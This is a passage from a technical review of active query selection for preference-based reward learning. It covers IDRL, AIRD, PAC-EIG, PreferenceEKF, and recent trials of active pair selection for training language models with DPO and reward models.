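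Lindner and colleagues also connect their problem to the transductive linear bandit, in which a learner tries to find the best item in one set by testing items from another. In their problem, the learner tries to find the best policy by asking questions. IDRL resembles RAGE, an existing algorithm for transductive linear bandits, but RAGE considers all pairs of candidates when choosing questions, while IDRL first picks one pair and then looks for a question. Lindner and colleagues describe this as an approximation, and they prove no bound on how many questions IDRL needs.

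### The version for neural networks

A neural network has no exact posterior to use in these formulas, so Lindner and colleagues train one network on comparisons of clips and treat every layer before the last as fixed. The reward is then a weighted sum, $\theta \cdot \phi$, of the features $\phi$ that those layers compute, and only the weights $\theta$ are uncertain.

Information Directed Reward Learning uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over $\theta$ with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the loss at those weights, so a weight counts as uncertain if changing it would barely worsen the fit to the answers. The earlier calculation then works again, with the new covariance in place of $\Sigma$ and the features each policy encounters in place of its state visits.

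This version keeps three candidate policies and periodically trains them further on newly sampled weights, because training new ones from scratch after every answer would take too long. The approximation leaves out uncertainty about the features, so if the earlier layers don't represent something that matters to the person, the computed variance won't reflect the omission.

### Experiments

In the tests, a program answered every question using a true reward function hidden from the learner. The simplest tests used 10 by 10 grids with random walls and 20 objects of ten types. After the same small number of questions, IDRL reached lower regret than IGR, EPD and random questions, partly because some objects are out of the agent's reach. Its estimate of the reward over the whole grid was usually less accurate. Comparisons took far more questions than ratings, with up to 300 per run against at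 most about 15.

Another small test showed that looking for the highest reward isn't enough either. The agent picks one of two paths and then moves along it at random. Every state on one path is worth 0.8, while the other path has a higher peak but a lower average. The learner has to compare the averages, but a rule that searches for the best single state uses its questions to find the peak.

The comparison probably understated how well EPD can perform. To save computation, Lindner and colleagues considered only an optimistic answer to each question. Daniel and colleagues had already tried this and found that it needed more ratings than considering a pessimistic answer or considering both.

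In the driving task, the learner compared trajectories from policies optimised for 200 sampled reward functions. IDRL did best, but its lead over IGR was small. Wilde and colleagues had found the same in their version of this task, where maximum regret only pulled ahead once they added features. A likely reason is that with just a few weights, all of which affect how the car drives, almost anything the learner finds out about the reward also helps it choose a policy. Maximum regret did worse here than Wilde and colleagues had reported. They hadn't released their code, so Lindner and colleagues couldn't trace the cause. (For their own experiments, Lindner and colleagues published the code, but they don't maintain it.)

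The largest gains came in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant", had to move to a goal and stop there. The learner asked for ratings of short clips from anywhere in the corridor. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings, with a margin of error of 1 or less on each figure.

| | Swimmer-Corridor | Ant-Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
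| IGR | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated once, at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first asked about clips near the starting point and moved further along as the learned policy did. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, and IGR did no better than chance. This task suits IDRL well because the reward has separate weights for each cell, 39 in total. A rating from one end of the corridor therefore gives little information about the other end, and many of the weights don't matter until the robot reaches their cells.

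The neural-network version of IDRL learned eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from 1,400 comparisons each. Averaged over the tasks, it learned good policies faster than IGR or random questions. It was clearly better on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and about equal on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it did worse than random questions, even though this was the one task used to tune how often IDRL updates its candidates. With only five runs per task, some of the variation may be noise, but Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from which clips were available to ask about. IDRL could also draw clips from its candidate policies, which the baselines didn't have. Removing this advantage usually made IDRL worse, but improved it on Swimmer.

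None of these experiments included AIRD, which the paper doesn't cite. The results for IGR count against AIRD's criterion when the agent will stay in one environment, but they provide no evidence about menus of reward functions.

### The price in computing, and the next environment

IDRL took about 40 hours per run in the corridors, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the baselines. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but increased regret, as the table shows. On the MuJoCo tasks, IDRL took about 80 hours on one GPU, compared with 20 for the baselines.

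Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who answers the questions. At the speed of the raters in Christiano and colleagues' study, 1,400 comparisons take about an hour and a half. Using 60 extra GPU hours to choose better questions makes little sense when the same raters could answer more of them. The extra computation makes more sense for the corridor's 20 ratings if an expert has to study a clip carefully for each one. Lindner and colleagues recommend IDRL only where asking fewer questions matters more than reducing computation.

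They also warn that IDRL may be a poor choice for learning a reward function that has to work in other environments. They measured regret in the environment where the learner had asked its questions, whereas Mindermann and colleagues tested AIRD on environments it hadn't seen. One remedy they propose is to choose questions for a distribution of environments.

How serious this is depends on what the environments have in common. Wilde and colleagues trained on one driving scenario and then changed where the other car started. The error in the learned behaviour had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in the new scenarios, while the error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28. In the task with 18 areas, neither error predicted the error in new scenarios, because each weight applied to a single place and a new route passed through different ones. The food example is closer to this second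 task. If someone opens a wall and brings the pear within reach, a robot that asked only about the apple and the corn has learned nothing about the pear's value.

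## After 2021: other aims for a question, and trials on language models

AIRD and IDRL each choose questions with a fixed aim. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the system's builder set the aim. The builder specifies what the learned reward function must get right and in which domain, and the learner chooses its questions only for that purpose.

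### Learning the reward up to an equivalence

The specification takes the form of an alignment function $f(r, r')$, which is high when two reward functions agree in the way that matters, for instance when they rank the same trajectories in the same order. Ideally, the learner would maximise the agreement between its estimate and the true reward. It doesn't know the true reward, so it draws pairs of reward functions from its posterior and measures how well they agree with each other. Once every plausible pair agrees, it no longer matters which reward function is the true one. The best question is the one with the highest expected agreement after the answer $y$:

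$$q^* \in \arg\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{r, r' \sim P(\cdot \mid D, q, y)}\big[f(r, r')\big]$$

As with information gain, the learner can avoid trial updates, because Bayes' rule turns this into an average over the current posterior:

$$q^* \in \arg\max_q \sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r,r'}\big[P(y \mid q, r)\,P(y \mid q, r')\,f(r, r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(y \mid q, r)\big]}$$

The learner can therefore draw one sample of reward functions per round and reuse it for every candidate question.

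In a made-up example, four reward functions, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and the person never errs. A and B rank all behaviours the same way, and C and D share a different ranking. Let $f$ be 1 for two reward functions with the same ranking and 0 otherwise. One question separates A and B from C and D, and another separates A and C from B and D. Each gives exactly 1 bit about the reward, so they tie on information gain. But the first question raises the average agreement from 0.5 to 1, after which the learner can stop, while the second leaves it at 0.5.

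AIRD's criterion, information gain on the reward's parameters, is the special case where $f$ is the logarithm of $r$'s posterior probability after the answer. The average of this $f$ over the posterior is the negative of the entropy, so the best question is the one that lowers the entropy most. Because this $f$ does not depend on $r'$, no two reward functions count as equivalent, however alike they are in practice.

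One could also set $f$ to minus the regret, under $r'$, of the best policy for $r$, so that the learner chooses questions to reduce regret directly. Ellis and colleagues didn't try this. It would require a planner that finds the best policy for every sampled reward function, and they had criticised Wilde and colleagues' maximum-regret method for needing such a planner.

They tested three versions of $f$. The first measures how well each reward function predicts the answers implied by the other. The second is EPIC, an existing distance between reward functions that ignores differences such as potential shaping. The third converts each reward function into a probability distribution over a fixed set of trajectories and compares the distributions. The trajectories used in $f$ can come from the domain where the system will be deployed, even if the questions come from a different one. This is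 a practical way to address Lindner and colleagues' warning that IDRL may suit new environments poorly.

All three tasks involved such a move:

- In a synthetic task with 15 features, every feature followed a standard normal distribution in the questions, but ten of them were always close to −1 or 1 in the target domain.
- In a simulated feeding task, the questions showed one model of robot arm, and the learned reward had to work for another. The unknown was where the patient wanted the spoon.
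- In a text task, the learner asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and then had to judge comments from a philosophy forum.

On each task, every version that Ellis and colleagues ran beat information gain. The paper's headline improvement of up to 85% is in how well the learned reward agrees with the true one in the new domain. They didn't train any policies, so the figure doesn't measure a policy's return. All the answers were simulated, and about 95% of them were correct. In the text task, a random weighting of features such as sentiment and readability stood in for a reader's taste.

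Information gain was also the only baseline, so the results don't show whether the method beats IDRL. The builder needs sample trajectories from the new domain before the first question. Those are easy to collect for a second robot arm, but not for an environment nobody has foreseen.

### Information about the policy's mistakes

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) kept to a single environment and aimed for low regret. Their learner picks a state and asks an expert to demonstrate what to do from there. The expert makes mistakes, as in the usual answer model.

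The goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For the current policy $\pi$, the method considers the immediate regret in each state $s$:

$$R(s) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi(s))$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from $s$, and $Q^*(s, \pi(s))$ is the expected return from taking the policy's action once and acting optimally afterwards. The method makes the same comparison against each alternative action and labels the policy's choice correct (no loss), approximately correct (a loss below $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$) or not correct. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ because a loss of that size at every step adds up to $\epsilon$ after discounting. The acquisition function, PAC-EIG (EIG is expected information gain), picks the state where a demonstration would reveal the most about these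 labels.

The same paper proposes Reward-EIG, which maximises information about the reward itself. A learner using Reward-EIG may ask how bad a state is even when it already knows the state is bad enough to avoid, whereas a learner using PAC-EIG has no reason to.

IDRL has no bound on the number of questions it needs, but PAC-EIG does. As long as no policy meets the PAC standard, there must be some state where the policy has a real chance of making a serious mistake. The expert would act differently there depending on whether the policy is right, so a demonstration yields at least some minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty $h$ is finite, so it can't go on gaining that much forever. For $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

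$$\frac{4\,h\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

Earlier proofs had assumed a perfect expert, so observing the expert once in each state was enough to determine the best policy. Allowing the expert to make mistakes makes the bound very loose. With 100 states, four actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and the paper's own limit on $h$, the bound exceeds a trillion demonstrations.

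In the experiments, an expert annotated one state at a time on a 10 by 10 grid with random rewards and only two possible starting states. A variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state's regret by how often the policy visits it reached zero regret within about 50 annotations, ahead of Reward-EIG. Plain PAC-EIG, the version in the theorems, did about as well as Reward-EIG, so the improvement came from the weighting and not from the switch to regret alone.

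On an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, choosing questions for information about the reward worked as well as choosing them for information about regret. This is likely because almost all of the reward function affects what the agent should do if it can start in any square. IDRL's small lead in the driving task likely has the same explanation, that almost all of the reward function matters there too.

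Bajgar and colleagues' two methods also avoided a failure of an older rule, which selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One of their grids had a "jail" that the agent could never leave, so all actions there were equally good and the expert chose at random. The older rule selected the jail every time, and the demonstrations there taught the agent nothing. With either new method, the agent found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

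### Parameter information for neural networks

Researchers still use information gain on the reward's parameters, partly because it requires no policies. But the posterior over those parameters is hard to represent when the reward is a neural network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem to a few hundred dimensions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on a small set of answers and finds the main directions in which its weights move, 200 of them in most experiments. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements, then maintains a Gaussian posterior over those directions, updating it after each answer without revisiting earlier ones. To score a question, the learner samples 100 networks from the posterior and computes the information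 gain from their predictions.

Lindner and colleagues treated every layer except the last as fixed. PreferenceEKF can represent uncertainty in all the layers, but only along the chosen directions.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded trajectories that includes walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each run used 60 simulated comparisons. PreferenceEKF predicted unseen preferences at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble and over 40 times as fast as a sampling method applied to the last layer. It also had the lowest calibration error on the one task where they measured it. Results were promising on V-D4RL, an image-based benchmark, after a pretrained network condensed the images.

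The evidence for choosing questions actively is weaker than the evidence for the posterior. In the paper's significance tests, PreferenceEKF with actively chosen questions did not clearly beat PreferenceEKF with random ones. Policies trained on the rewards from the active methods were also about equally good. When the answers came from crowdworkers instead of a simulation, no method predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to raters who want different things, which a single Gaussian can't represent. Most of their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so they don't know whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a language model.

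### Language models: the early failure

Asking fewer questions could save a lot of labelling time when training language models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculated that 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work. They fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from a single language model with 417 million parameters and used it to choose 4,096 comparisons from a large set that people had already labelled. Choosing the comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random, and neither did two other active rules.

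To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a trained model whose answer probabilities they knew exactly. The ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors poorly, with a correlation of 0.36 at best. They suspected the ensemble's members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. If so, the problem was the posterior, and the experiment provides little evidence about which questions would be worth asking with a good posterior. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, found that model size and initialisation made the most difference, and that most earlier work could have benefited from other design choices.

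### Two trials from 2026 that seem to conflict

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) again found little benefit from choosing pairs actively rather than at random. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, a rule selected pairs of them, another model judged which response in each pair was better, and the first model was trained further on the judged pairs. The active rule kept the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward (the reward that DPO training implies).

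Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, this rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs. Here are some results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, when the aim was harmlessness. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

| Judge | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, active pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 0.61 | 0.62 |
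| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Active selection did help where training was unstable. With one judge, training on random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average over three runs, while training on actively selected pairs left it unchanged. Win rates can be misleading in such cases. In one run, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty responses, but its win rate was still above 0.70.

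Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds without it, about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues treat this as a serious drawback of active selection. It would matter much less with human raters, because three extra minutes is less than the time Gleave and Irving allowed for a single comparison. The extra time also produced no reliable improvement, which is the stronger objection.

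Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), including IDRL co-author Andreas Krause, got a very different result in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models. A reward model with an ensemble of small networks on top estimated the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. A rule then picked two responses, a large language model judged them, and the reward model learned from the judgment.

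Their two new rules select pairs with a large gap in quality. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) samples from the posterior twice and takes the best response under one sample and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of how clearly one response beats the other. The table compares these with three other rules. The first column shows how much the resulting data improved an 8-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks, and the second shows how much it improved a reward model on a fifth. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

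| Rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain which response is better) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (always the same large and small model) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The fine-tuned model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen using the new rules than with 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that one sixth of the labels can be enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

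DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, asks no questions and assumes that the larger model's response is better, yet it had the highest score for fine-tuning with DPO. A good part of the gain there must therefore come from how useful the pairs are as training examples, regardless of what the judge's answers reveal. Many such pairs would be uninformative as questions. If the learner is already 95% sure which response will win, the answer provides at most 0.29 bits on average. However, DeltaQwen did badly on reward models and lost much of its advantage under two other training algorithms, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

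The pool of responses is a more likely cause of the disagreement with Oh and colleagues than their rule, whose second step also favours large gaps. They drew every response from the model in training, so the candidates were probably close in quality. Thirty models of different sizes offer much larger gaps in quality. Oh and colleagues also tried only one active rule, which they list among their limitations.

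### Large gaps or near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite of DRTS and DeltaUCB. They want a reward model that predicts the preferred response correctly for every pair. If the learner is already confident which response is better, then the exact size of the gap is irrelevant, however uncertain it may be. Their greedy rule scores a pair $z$ by

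$$D(z) - |\hat\theta \cdot z|$$

where $|\hat\theta \cdot z|$ is the estimated gap in reward and $D(z)$ is the margin of error on it. The highest scores go to pairs that look close and could still go either way.

Lindner and colleagues raised the same objection to IGR, but about choosing a policy rather than the better of two responses. Zhao and Jun give an example with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that uses only the margin of error treats all the pairs alike until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Their rule takes on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

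Zhao and Jun also report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data. But they leave open how a better reward model affects the language model trained with it. The results of Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a better reward model doesn't always produce a better language model, since InfoMax did slightly better than random selection for reward models but clearly worse for fine-tuning. It's also unsettled which rule is best for reward models alone. DeltaUCB did best there by seeking large gaps, but Melikidze and colleagues didn't test Zhao and Jun's rule.

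### No direct test of AIRD or IDRL

None of these trials used AIRD's or IDRL's way of choosing questions. The method most similar to IDRL is probably the one in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025). It applies the same Laplace approximation to the last layer of a reward model and picks the response that looks best under a sampled reward function. It then chooses a second response to compare with the first, using one of two rules. One rule takes the response whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain, which resembles IDRL's search for the most uncertain pair of policies but uses single responses instead. Cercola and colleagues report better results from the same number of labels, but the language model had only 70 million parameters. *CoAct* (2026), another active method for language models,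 was compared with random selection and three rules based on entropy or the model's confidence, but not with IDRL.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of either method on a language model. Testing IDRL would require keeping several fine-tuned language models as candidate policies and training them further as the answers came in, while testing AIRD would require fine-tuning a language model on every reward function in the pool before asking the first question.
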